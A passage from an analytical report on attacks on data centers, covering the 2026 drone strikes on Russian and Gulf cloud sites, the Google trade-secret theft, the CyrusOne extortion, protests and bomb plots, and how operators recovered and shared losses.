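*P*(*k*) = C(6, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(6 − *k*),

where C(6, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites out of six. There are 20 ways to choose three, so the chance of losing exactly three is 20 × 0.000001 × 0.97, or about 0.000019. The chances of losing four, five or six are so small that they hardly change the total, which is about 2 weeks in 100,000. The table turns such chances into average waiting times, and does the same for a cloud region with three zones.

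| Failures in the same week | Six sites | Three zones |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | Once in 17 weeks | Once in 34 weeks |
| At least two | Once in 13 years | Once in 64 years |
| At least three | Once in 980 years | Once in 19,000 years |

By this estimate, a company that can cope with losing one of six sites should have serious trouble only about once in 13 years, and should lose three sites together about once in a thousand years. Ukraine hit three of Yandex's sites in four days. The Kaluga site lost only part of its equipment, so the loss of two whole sites may be the fairer comparison, but that should also have been rare.

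The multiplication is correct, but it applies only if one site's failure doesn't make another's more likely. An attacker who has successfully hit one site has the drones, the crews and a reason to try another. Suppose that, in addition to ordinary faults, an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance each week of disabling three sites together. The company should then expect to lose three sites about once in 19 years instead of once in 980. Better equipment would barely help, because halving each site's chance of accidental failure would make accidental triple failures eight times rarer but leave the attacks as frequent as before.

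The number of surviving sites also matters less than how much work they can take on. If six equal sites together carry as much work as five can handle, each normally runs at 83% of its capacity. After one loss, the other five run at full capacity. After three losses, the remaining three can carry only 60% of the work. For three sites to carry all of it, the company would have had to own 67% more capacity from the start and normally leave half of the total idle.

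Yandex's sites were not equal, but the pattern was similar. After the Vladimir strike, the company said that its remaining infrastructure was unstable and its cloud was in emergency mode. An industry analyst quoted by Meduza took this to mean that Yandex had run out of spare capacity. An AI company with a gigawatt of computing equipment spread over six sites would have to spend about $25 billion, at Epoch AI's prices, to add 67% more equipment. Few companies would spend that much to prepare for an attack that may never happen.

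Amazon's zones failed together because cloud companies keep zones close enough to copy data between them quickly, and that distance adds little to the flight of a drone that has already crossed the Gulf. Six months after drones hit two UAE facilities on one morning, Amazon was still repairing or had abandoned each of the region's three zones.

A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, before the company had fully restored the region. Slow repairs make such overlapping failures much more likely, even without an attacker. If each of two remaining zones has a 1% chance of failing in any week, the chance that at least one fails is 2% during a one-week repair and 41% during a six-month repair. A design that depends on repairing the first zone quickly can therefore fail in a war, when replacement parts arrive late and crews may have to work under fire.

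Extra copies of data are much cheaper than extra capacity, because a copy needs only storage until somebody uses it. In *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026), Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, says that keeping copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data. Jones also prices an underground bunker, which costs about twice as much to build as a new facility above ground. A company could store a one-terabyte AI model abroad for very little, though it would then have another copy to protect from thieves. If the data center running the model were destroyed, the company would still have the model but could not serve anyone with it until it found enough chips to run it.

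The copies also have to be somewhere the attacker can't or won't strike. Amazon's customers could choose a region on another continent. Russia's digital sovereignty policy requires companies to store data inside the country, so many of their backup sites were within range of the same drones. Ukraine's copies in allied countries were safer because Russia would have had to attack a NATO member, and risk a wider war, to destroy many of them.

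### Why Ukraine hit these sites

The three Yandex sites that Ukraine hit were all outside the Moscow region, which has Russia's strongest air defenses, as Meduza's *Ukrainian drones are hitting Russia’s biggest data centers* (2026) points out. Two of the company's other three main sites are near Moscow. Ukraine therefore hit three of the four sites outside the protected region and neither of the two inside it, as the mathematical models predict for an attacker who looks for the weakest target.

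The same pattern could easily have arisen by chance, though. Of the 20 ways to choose three of the six sites, four include only sites outside the Moscow region, so an attacker who ignored air defenses would have picked one of those combinations 20% of the time.

The other strikes somewhat strengthen the explanation. The Sberbank and VK sites were also far from Moscow. Distance doesn't explain this, since Vladimir, Balakovo and St. Petersburg are all farther from Ukraine than Moscow is. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer was in Moscow, yet Ukraine struck the bank's site at Balakovo, where the new one was not yet running.

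But Ukraine had not stopped attacking Moscow. Meduza reported on October 14 that almost 200 Ukrainian drones had flown toward the city. If some of them were heading for data centers and Russian defenses shot them down, Ukraine tried to hit the protected sites and failed. From outside, this would look the same as Ukraine avoiding those sites. The defenses would have protected Moscow's data centers in either case, but this would be displacement only if Ukraine avoided them.

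The strikes may also have been intended to damage Russian AI. Sasovo reportedly housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and Vladimir the third. Reuters described the strikes as appearing to target Russia's AI ambitions. But the choice of sites is weak evidence for this explanation too. Four of the 20 possible combinations of three Yandex sites include both Sasovo and Vladimir, so an attacker choosing three sites at random would hit both 20% of the time. No report places a supercomputer at Kaluga, whose 63 megawatts would make it attractive to an attacker who wanted to cause a large outage.

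The damage to Russian AI is also uncertain, because neither Yandex nor Sberbank has said whether it lost any supercomputers. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race". He may be right if the Sasovo machines were in the wing that burned. Yandex has said that its supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, a 2020 model that is old by the standards of American AI companies. The chips would still be hard to replace, because Western sanctions force Russian buyers to import them through intermediaries at high prices. By Sberbank's own estimate, Russian models were already up to nine months behind the leading American and Chinese ones.

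Zelensky described the strikes as retaliation for Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers, telling reporters, "We always respond in kind." The timing supports this, since the first Yandex strike came about two weeks after the September attacks on Kyiv. Retaliation can explain why Ukraine turned to data centers but not why it chose these ones, so the other explanations could also be true. Ukraine may have preferred sites whose loss would hurt Russia and chosen from those the ones its drones could reach.

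Ukraine seems to have added data centers to its targets without dropping any others. It was still striking oil refineries and the warehouses of online retailers, and on the night of the VK strike, drones also set fire to an oil terminal in St. Petersburg. It therefore does not appear to have attacked data centers because other targets had become too well defended. Data centers may also have been easier to damage. The Associated Press calls them even softer targets than refineries, because a fairly light explosive can do lasting harm to servers and the equipment that powers and cools them.

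Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones summarizes, argues instead that data centers are inherently no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended as national infrastructure. For Marks, the difference is whether a government also protects data centers with its air defenses. This is convincing for ballistic missiles, because a direct hit would wreck any of the three. For small drones, the Associated Press has the stronger argument, because the contents of a data center are more delicate than a steel tank. Russia's experience also supports part of Marks's argument, because its data centers suffered most where air defenses were thin.

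Yandex's sites had some defenses. Before the strikes, the authorities and the military had talked with the owners of such facilities about how to protect them. Videos of the attacks show small-arms fire at the drones, which Meduza attributes to mobile gun crews or automatic turrets. The gunfire didn't stop the drones, and Meduza concludes that defenses at a single site cannot repel a massed attack.

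Arithmetic supports that conclusion. If a gun crew has a 90% chance of stopping each drone, and the outcomes are independent, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 drones gets through. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 20, the crew would need a 99.5% chance of stopping each one. A network of radars, interceptors and guns along the route gives defenders several chances at each drone. But Nick Reiners of the consulting firm Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that Russia is a big country without enough air defenses to cover it.

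Nobody outside the two armies knows how often defenses worked. A drone that falls in a field causes no outage to report, and its intended target usually remains unknown. Zelensky said that Russia launched more than 2,200 attack drones at Ukraine in the last full week of September, but he did not say how many were aimed at data centers. The governor of the region around St. Petersburg gave the number of drones shot down on the night of the VK strike as 57, 95 and 126 in different statements, which may have been running totals.

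CNews' *Украинские БПЛА ударили по дата-центру VK. Склад Ozon тоже атакован* (2026) counts five Russian data centers attacked in less than two weeks. The public record doesn't show how many Ukraine tried to hit, so an owner can't use it to estimate the chance that an attack on a defended site would succeed. The five attacks could mean that every attempt got through or, if Ukraine tried to hit 50 data centers, that Russian defenses stopped 90% of the attempts.

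## Theft, intrusion and sabotage outside war

Outside war zones, the best-documented attackers include an engineer with a valid login, an extortion gang, several groups of protesters and a would-be bomber. None is known to have broken into a working computer hall. They targeted files, business records, a building site and an official's home. A data center's inner fences and cages do little to protect any of these.

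### An engineer with a valid login

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. Three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files about the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large AI models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Some of the files described chips meant to reduce Google's reliance on Nvidia. Trial evidence showed that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He also founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

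A limit on outgoing data would not have stopped him. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes. At 1 megabit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take 93 days, but sending those pages would take 48 seconds. Even the limit of 5% of a model's size per year would delay them by only about an hour. Diagrams would take longer, but protecting designs still depends mainly on controlling who can read them and noticing where the copies go.

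Google was slow to notice Ding's uploads. According to the March 2024 indictment, he first copied the material into notes on his company laptop and converted it to another format, which helped the uploads escape immediate detection. Google detected a later upload that he made from China in December 2023. He told a company investigator that he wanted the files as evidence of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had presented himself to Beijing investors as the head of a Chinese company. It then locked his laptop, searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at an office door on days when Ding was in China.

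The monitoring had therefore produced one useful alarm, which Ding had explained away. The Y-12 guards similarly mistook hammering for maintenance work. Ding's need to advertise his company exposed the full theft, and a spy working for a foreign government would not have to advertise.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the theft "a calculated breach of trust". In August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in a ruling quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He acquitted Ding of espionage because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in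 China were affiliated with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

The seven theft convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

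The acquittal makes the case look worse for company security. Ding was disorganized and had no proven state support, yet he kept his first uploads secret for about 19 months. A more disciplined thief might have kept them secret for longer. The case can't show how often that happens, because careless thieves are the most likely to be caught.

### Records from a data center landlord

CyrusOne runs about 50 data centers in the United States, and its customers include Microsoft and Meta. On August 20, 2026, an extortion group called ShinyHunters threatened to publish an unnamed victim's data. Three days later it named CyrusOne as the victim and said it wanted $13 million, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*. CyrusOne did not comment at the time, so the only detailed account came from ShinyHunters.

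The group later published some data. Have I Been Pwned, a website where people can check whether their details have leaked, describes the data in its entry *CyrusOne Data Breach* as "allegedly obtained from the company". The entry confirms much less than ShinyHunters claimed.

| What ShinyHunters said it had | What Have I Been Pwned found in the published data |
|---|---|
| 12.9 million records from Salesforce, a system for managing customers | 373,500 email addresses, with names, job titles, phone numbers and addresses |
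| More than 8,300 employee records | Employee records, number not given |
| Over 600 gigabytes of internal files | Support tickets and other information about operations |
| Floor plans and electrical diagrams | Not mentioned |
| Badge audits, key inventories and passwords | Not mentioned |

The gap could mean that ShinyHunters exaggerated to frighten its victim, or that it kept the most valuable files to sell. But Have I Been Pwned mainly catalogs personal data, so it might not list a floor plan even if the group had published one. The evidence therefore supports the theft of business records fairly well but does not confirm the theft of building plans.

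Researchers quoted by TechRadar warned that "you can't patch a building". An owner can change a password in a minute, but moving a wall takes far longer. Still, knowing the layout may not help an intruder much. It made little difference in Ozkutuk and Chirayath's simulations, because the site had no very weak route. Leaked plans would do the most harm at a site that relied on keeping a weak door secret. Leaked key and badge records could be worse, since they might help an intruder pass as someone authorized to be there.

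ShinyHunters is best known for deceiving employees by telephone. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that it used such calls to take more than a billion records from companies that store their data with Salesforce. A call is therefore the most likely way into CyrusOne's records too, though nobody has confirmed this. If so, the security failure was in an employee's access to an office system, outside the computer halls.

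An earlier attack on CyrusOne shows the value of keeping the systems for different services apart. In December 2019, ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) disrupted service for six customers whose systems the company managed, mostly at its New York site, according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center provider CyrusOne hit by ransomware attack* (2019). ZDNet's *Ransomware attack hits major US data center provider* reports the company's statement that the attack did not involve its main business of renting space to customers who run their own machines.

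### Protests, gunfire and a bomb plot

In July 2026 members of the climate group Extinction Rebellion threw water balloons filled with a corrosive mixture at the foundation of an unfinished data center in Amsterdam. They wanted to weaken the concrete and rust the steel inside, according to Human Events' *Dutch climate agitators attack future Microsoft data center with acid-filled water balloons* (2026). Pure Data Centres Group, which is building the 78-megawatt site, reportedly for Microsoft, said the attack had no effect on construction and that it would seek charges. The activists had reason to exaggerate the damage and the developer to play it down, but a few balloons probably did little to a foundation made to carry a tower about 90 meters high.

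On November 6 protesters broke into a Microsoft construction site in Amsterdam, apparently the same one. ABC News' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026) reports that some climbed a crane and set off flares while others clashed with police. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam*, reports that a climate and justice group organized the protest, that other groups then joined, and that some of their members stormed the site. The fence did not keep them out, and police were still removing people late that afternoon. A response that takes hours is good enough for protesters seeking attention but would be far too slow to stop intruders who had come to wreck equipment.

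Flashpoint warns that a large crowd can overwhelm hired guards and give a saboteur cover. This is plausible, because the usual response-time calculations assume that there are only a few intruders and that the guards have nothing else to do. But its example is the July balloon attack, which happened overnight and apparently did no serious harm.

The Amsterdam campaign also shows that some attackers don't move on to easier targets. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that two groups, Extinction Rebellion and Geef Tegengas, demonstrated during the summer against a Microsoft project in the same part of the city. Both took part again in November. Another company's less protected data center is no substitute for activists who oppose a particular building, so better protection at the site is more likely to prevent damage than to shift it elsewhere.

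Attackers may still target people instead of the facility. Bloomberg Government reported in April 2026 that someone had shot at the home of an Indianapolis official who had backed a local data center. Officials and employees live outside the secured perimeter, as diplomats did when the United States fortified its embassies.

In 2021 the FBI stopped a plot to bomb an Amazon data center in Virginia before the plotter reached the site. According to the US Justice Department, a member of the public told the FBI about alarming posts on a militia website by Seth Pendley, a Texan. Pendley described his plan to an informant, who introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives seller. Agents arrested Pendley in April after he collected what he thought were bombs, and a judge later sentenced him to ten years in prison.

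Pendley hoped to knock out about 70% of the internet. That was a large overestimate, since even military strikes on three Amazon facilities in the Gulf disrupted services mainly in that region. Police stopped him with the help of a stranger who reported his posts. He never tested Amazon's fences or guards, so the case provides no evidence of how well they work. It also doesn't show whether he could have obtained a working bomb from anyone else.

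### What cheaper attacks change

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that their methods were not new, but were faster, cheaper and more persistent. On December 5, according to Newsweek, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Neither warning gives a rate of attacks on data centers, which are only one kind of critical infrastructure.

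Cheaper attacks can make a company a worthwhile target even if its defenses haven't changed. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a success is worth $500,000 to a gang, so an attempt brings in $5,000 on average. If an attempt costs $10,000, the gang loses an average of $5,000 each time. If AI agents cut the cost to $1,000, it gains an average of $4,000. A budget of $100,000 would also cover 100 attempts instead of ten, which raises the chance of at least one success from about 10% to 63% if the attempts are independent.

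AI agents most weaken defenses that work by taking up an expert's time. A site may be relying on such a defense if its control equipment is old and few people understand it, if a known flaw would take weeks of skilled work to exploit, or if the company is too small to be worth a gang's attention. Other defenses don't depend on the price of labor. An attacker can't exploit a flaw that the owner has removed, and adding AI agents doesn't move a terabyte through a slow cable any faster.

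Ratings based on an attacker's budget also go out of date. RAND's SL2 assumes an attacker with $10,000. If AI made attacks ten times cheaper, one that used to cost $100,000 would fit that budget, and a company could fall below SL2 without changing anything. A company rated in 2024 therefore needs to be tested again with 2026 tools.

Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws. In a simplified version of Ross Anderson's example, a program has 100,000 flaws, and each year the attacker tests it for 1,000 hours and the defender for 10 million hours. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies both sides' testing by the same factor and the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker can use it.

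| Testing by both sides | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Flaws the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 37% | 3.7 |
| 50 times as much | 50 | 0.7% | 0.3 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 0.005% | 0.005 |

At first, cheap testing helps the attacker, who finds more flaws while many are still unfixed. With much more testing, the defender finds almost all of them, leaving the attacker almost nothing to use. Real programs won't follow these numbers closely, but the example suggests that security could get worse before it gets better. The improvement also depends on quick repairs. Office software may be fixed within days, but operators have reason to postpone updates to cooling controllers, which could remain less secure for years.

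The NCSC believes good security practice would still prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. This fits its findings about attackers' methods. If AI mostly speeds up known attacks, then known remedies such as strong logins and installing updates promptly should still work. Good practice is probably the best advice for an ordinary company. But stopping "nearly all" attacks still lets more through as the total grows. If good practice stops 99% of attempts, 100 attempts lead to one successful attack and 1,000 lead to ten. The agency also can't count attacks that nobody noticed, and the most capable attackers work hard to avoid detection.

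### Which attacks become public

Public reports are a poor guide to how often attacks succeed, especially thefts. Google took more than a year to find Ding's first uploads even though it had his network history, and a company with worse records might never have found them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that no theft of model weights had been confirmed as of December 2025, but this is only weak evidence that none had happened.

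Companies don't announce every theft they find. Data center owners may have to disclose some incidents under more than 50 state breach laws or under federal rules, according to Bloomberg Government. The state laws mainly protect personal data, so a company may have more freedom to stay silent about a stolen chip design than about stolen customer details.

Extortion also distorts the record, because a gang that makes "pay or leak" threats mostly exposes the victims who refuse to pay. ThaiCERT's *ShinyHunters Publishes Allegedly Stolen Charter Communications Data* (2026) describes a release that followed a US telecommunications company's reported refusal. Attacks on companies that paid may never become public. Some analysts try to allow for this, as Harpur (2026) does in *The State of Ransomware* by counting disclosed and undisclosed attacks separately.

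Foiled plots get much more publicity than successful ones. Prosecutors announce arrests, and trials put the details on record. Suppose attackers attempt 100 thefts and 60 succeed. If owners notice 30% of the successes and disclose half of those, nine become public. If 80% of the 40 failures also become public, there are 41 public cases, 32 of them failures. Someone relying on those cases would estimate a success rate of 22%, when the true rate is 60%.

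Some accounts also overstate incidents. Gangs exaggerate what they stole, activists exaggerate what they damaged, and security companies sell more when customers are worried. Flashpoint says that US data centers face a rapid increase in physical threats but gives no figures. Even for well-covered cases, reports give different numbers. The Hacker News (2026) says Ding stole "over 2,000 documents", while Bloomberg Government says "over 100", probably because The Hacker News counted pages as documents. Miller reports his fine as $2,500, and Business Today (2026) reports it as $25,000.

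Sabotage is harder to hide than theft. If someone shut down a large cloud site, thousands of customers would notice within minutes, and the operator would have to explain the outage even if it concealed the cause. The scarcity of reported cases outside war is therefore fairly good evidence that successful sabotage on that scale has been rare. It is much weaker evidence that few intruders are already inside power or cooling systems, waiting to act.

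## How operators and governments respond after an attack

An operator can keep a theft secret but not a long outage, and outsiders can follow the recovery through status pages and customer notices. The 2026 strikes led to two long recoveries. Yandex declared its cloud back to normal after six weeks, while Amazon still could not give its Gulf customers a recovery date after six months.

### The first hours and days

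After an attack, the safety of people on site takes priority over the equipment. Firefighters usually want the power off before they spray water near electrical equipment, so halls that the strike missed may also shut down. Crews also have to consider a second strike, since Russia hit one Kyiv data center twice in one morning. Kommersant reported that the first two strikes on Yandex injured nobody.

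The operator then moves work to the sites that still run, which soon fill up. Yandex restricted the extra computing power that customers could order, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Without such a limit, thousands of customers would order replacement machines at once and could crowd out work that was still running. Rationing protects customers who already have machines at a second site, but those who planned to save money by renting them only after a failure can't get the machines they need when many others order on the same day.

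Customers also had trouble finding out what was wrong. On October 11 Yandex's monitoring system was down, and the company warned of delays in technical support. Some users of its payment service couldn't reach their money. Yandex told them the money was safe but could not say when everything would work again, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

*Yandex Says Ride and Delivery Services Are Available Again* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Yandex's taxi rides and deliveries were available again by October 19, while its business cloud was still restricted. Yandex says it restored the main cloud services on October 23. It may have put its own consumer services first, or they may have been easier to restart than the separate systems of many thousands of businesses.

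Amazon and Yandex also sent customers to different places. Amazon could offer its own regions on other continents, while Yandex turned to its competitors. By October 9, Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud had agreed to take in affected Yandex customers quickly, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» договорился с облачными провайдерами о помощи клиентам Yandex Cloud* (2026). Nine days later, drones attacked a VK data center. It is unclear whether any of Yandex's customers had moved there, but moving to a competitor within range of the same drones is less safe than moving to a region on another continent.

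Moving data also takes time. A company with 100 terabytes needs more than nine days to copy it out at 1 gigabit per second, or about 22 hours at 10 gigabits per second. Amazon's customers in Bahrain had at least four weeks between the first warning and the loss of the region, so most could have finished even at the slower speed. Yandex's customers had three days between the first strike and the third. A company with the same amount of data that started copying on October 8 at the slower speed would have moved about a third of it before the third strike, and less if other customers were using the same connections.

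A limit on outgoing data slows the evacuation of model weights as much as their theft, so an AI company that uses one can't rely on transferring its weights over the network after the first strike. It has to store an encrypted copy elsewhere beforehand or have a courier carry one out of a site that may be under attack.

### What could be restored

After a strike, engineers may be able to recover data by connecting intact drives from the damaged building to working servers, or by using a copy stored at another site. If the drives are ruined and no copy exists, the data is permanently lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates from Yandex's 2025 results that the 3% of cloud data Yandex lost could be about 100,000 terabytes. This estimate is rough because, as EconoTimes' *Yandex Says 2.84% of Yandex Cloud Customer Data Is Unrecoverable* (2026)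 notes, Yandex did not say how much data the percentage represents, how many customers lost data or how it calculated the figure.

Ukraine hit three of Yandex's six sites, but Yandex said that customers with backups lost nothing. If a customer's data was at one of the damaged sites and the backup was at another site chosen at random, the backup had a 40% chance of being at a damaged site too, because two of the other five were hit. If no backups were lost, Yandex had probably stored them somewhere safer, kept several copies or salvaged the drives.

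In Bahrain, copies in several zones did not help, and a customer needed one outside the region. The number of copies therefore matters less than whether one attacker can reach them all. Yandex's backups survived inside Russia, so it did not need a copy abroad, though Ukraine might have reached more sites if it had kept attacking.

Before the attacks, Yandex's customers had to turn on backups themselves. Backups are now on by default for new virtual machines, though customers can opt out, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). This is a simple and sensible change, because many people never alter a default setting. It apparently doesn't apply to older machines, so their owners still have to turn on backups themselves.

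Hardware is harder to replace than data. An industry source told Kommersant that new equipment for the three sites could take up to six months to arrive, and others in the market thought it nearly impossible to get many servers before the end of 2026. Yet Yandex told customers that the consequences of the attacks had ended on November 18, 41 days after the first strike. Kommersant reports that by then the company was also offering computing power in zones it had opened in October and November. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* calls these zones secret.

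If both reports are right, Yandex recovered mainly by moving its cloud to other buildings, without waiting to rebuild the damaged ones. An operator can move much faster if it has leased space and spare servers ready. But "back to normal" is the company's own description. Yandex also hasn't said how many customers left, and if many did, the cloud may have had a lighter load to support.

ServerNews reports that the three supercomputers, whose fate was unclear after the strikes, escaped damage, and Yandex has since moved them to a new location. This weakens the claim that the strikes set Russia far behind in AI, although the machines presumably stood idle during the move.

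Amazon's recovery was slower. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that in mid-September Amazon was still repairing its sites and gave no completion date, and that cruise missiles had struck the Bahrain data center months after the first drones. ServerNews' *Иран всё-таки «добил» облако AWS в Бахрейне* (2026) reports that Amazon intends to restore part of its service to affected customers. Amazon had less need to hurry than Yandex because it could keep serving most customers from other countries, so its slower recovery doesn't show that it was less competent.

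### Who bears the loss

On October 10, after the first two strikes, Yandex added a list of force majeure events to its services' terms of use. These are events outside a party's control that excuse it from doing what it promised in a contract. The list includes drone attacks, other effects of military action, terrorism, natural disasters and major industrial accidents. According to Kommersant, Yandex told the Russian outlet RBC that many of its services already had such terms and that it was only making them uniform.

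Yandex also waived all cloud fees for October, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Waives Cloud and Software Fees After Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). Normal billing resumed on November 1, but the full service guarantees did not return until November 19. Yandex says it charged only for services that worked during those 18 days.

Amazon waived fees after the Gulf strikes, and its standard customer agreement has long excused failures caused by war or terrorism. Waivers help customers but are small compared with what an outage can cost them. If a shop pays $300 a month for cloud service and loses $3,000 of sales a day, a ten-day outage costs it $30,000 in sales, and waiving the month's fee returns 1% of that.

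The argument for force majeure clauses is that a cloud company can't stop an army, and might go bankrupt when its customers most need it if it had to pay for every lost sale. The objection is that the company chooses where to put its sites and backups, including whether to store every copy within reach of the same drones. Each attack also weakens the excuse, because the next one is easier to foresee. In September 2026 a Russian operator could perhaps say that nobody expected drones to destroy a data center, but it can't say so now. A fair contract would excuse the outage but still hold the provider responsible for backups it had promised to keep elsewhere.

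Insurance covers little of the loss. Ordinary property policies commonly exclude war, and since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its cyber policies to exclude some state-backed attacks. Insurers may have to prove that an exclusion applies. Courts in New Jersey ruled that a war exclusion did not cover the drug company Merck's losses from NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to Russia's military. An insurer could more easily prove that a war exclusion applies to a drone strike that a government has announced.

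An owner can buy separate war cover, but an insurer has to charge at least the loss it expects. For a $1 billion site with a 1% chance of destruction each year, that is $10 million a year. If nearby strikes raise the chance to 5%, the minimum rises to $50 million, and the insurer may refuse to offer cover. Even an insured owner would wait much longer for a replacement transformer than for the payout.

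Customers will probably bear part of the cost through higher prices. SecurityLab's *Серверы уходят в бункеры* (2026) reports that people in the Russian market expect protection to add about 10% to providers' prices before inflation. Some experts it cites put the extra capital cost of shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections at 5–10% of a site's value. The people making these estimates may want to prepare customers for an increase. Prices were already rising before the attacks. The Insider calculates that some Yandex cloud services had gone up by 16.6% in two rounds by then.

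An extra 10% could pay for nets and walls, but not for enough spare capacity to survive a repeat of October. A company with six equal sites that can already run without one of them would need 67% more equipment to run without three. Shareholders also bear some of the loss. At the end of October, Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

### What has been built and what is only planned

Announcements after the strikes were much more ambitious than the work that followed. By early December 2026 the public record looked like this.

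| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Backups on by default at Yandex | In force for new virtual machines |
| New Yandex cloud zones | Operating |
| Drone protection at Russian data centers | Some operators are buying equipment and strengthening defenses |
| Russian government guidance | Issued, but nobody has said publicly which parts are mandatory |
| Underground data centers for Rostelecom, a Russian telecommunications company | In talks with the mining company Nornickel |
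| Data centers in Russia's coal regions | President Putin has ordered a program |
| Dispersed sites for the UAE's AI campus | Under review |
| Burial and air defenses for the UAE's AI campus | Under consideration |

Most of the work completed so far was quick and fairly cheap. The rest would take years, and a ceasefire or a budget change could end it. CNews describes Rostelecom's plan as still being worked out. It also reports that the coal program would start with Kuzbass and Yakutia, both in Asian Russia and far from Ukraine. Distance delays a drone and gives defenders more chances to stop it. It adds little delay for ordinary users, since a signal travels 3,000 kilometers through fiber and back in about 30 milliseconds.

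### Splitting up a campus

The UAE's project is the largest test of whether an AI campus can be redesigned to withstand war. The original plan was a single 5-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it will now probably become a network of sites across the country (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026). The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack.

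Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to being final or how it would affect costs and schedules. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said that work was going ahead as planned and that the details were under continuous review. Both accounts could be true, since construction of the first phase can continue while officials reconsider the rest.

In an April video, Iran had named Stargate UAE as a possible target and shown a map of a site near an air base that hosts US troops. The location had not been public, but two people confirmed it to Reuters. Being near a base may bring better air defenses, but this base had been attacked during the war.

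By Epoch AI's figures, 5 gigawatts of computing equipment and its buildings would cost about $190 billion. Dividing them equally among ten sites would limit the loss from an attack on one site to about $19 billion and leave the other nine working. Dispersal helps much less against an attacker with enough drones to hit several sites, as Yandex found.

The drawbacks of splitting a campus into smaller sites are easier to calculate than the benefits. A square campus of 26 square kilometers has a perimeter of about 20 kilometers. Ten square sites with the same total area have a combined perimeter of about 64 kilometers, more than three times as much fence to watch. Each site also needs its own guards, gatehouse, power connection and spare parts. A counter-drone crew that could protect one campus can't be at ten sites at once. Every site that runs the newest model has its own copy of the weights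 to protect.

Dispersal affects AI training more than it affects most other work. Chips that train one model together have to combine their results regularly, and links between cities carry much less data than the cables inside a building. Suppose two sites train a model with one trillion parameters. A training step takes 10 seconds, each exchange sends 2 terabytes over the link, and the chips wait while the data travels.

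| Speed of the link | Time per exchange | Extra time if sites exchange every step | Extra time if they exchange every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 s | 16% | 0.2% |
| 1 terabit per second | 16 s | 160% | 1.6% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 s | 1,600% | 16% |

The delay is small if the link between sites is very fast or the sites exchange data rarely. But when exchanges are rare, the sites' versions of the model drift apart, which can make training less efficient. Engineers can also send data while the chips keep computing, so real delays may be shorter. Distance adds little delay, because a signal needs only about 2 milliseconds to travel 200 kilometers and back. Splitting a campus therefore makes training harder and more expensive, but still possible. Running finished models across split sites is easier, since each site can answer users on its own.

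Dispersal may also help to keep customers. OpenAI was due to take a fifth of the UAE campus but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" with the UAE. A tenant might reasonably wait to see where the buildings will be before signing.

### Moving underground

UAE officials are considering putting some data centers underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that parts of Dubai's new main airport may also go below ground.

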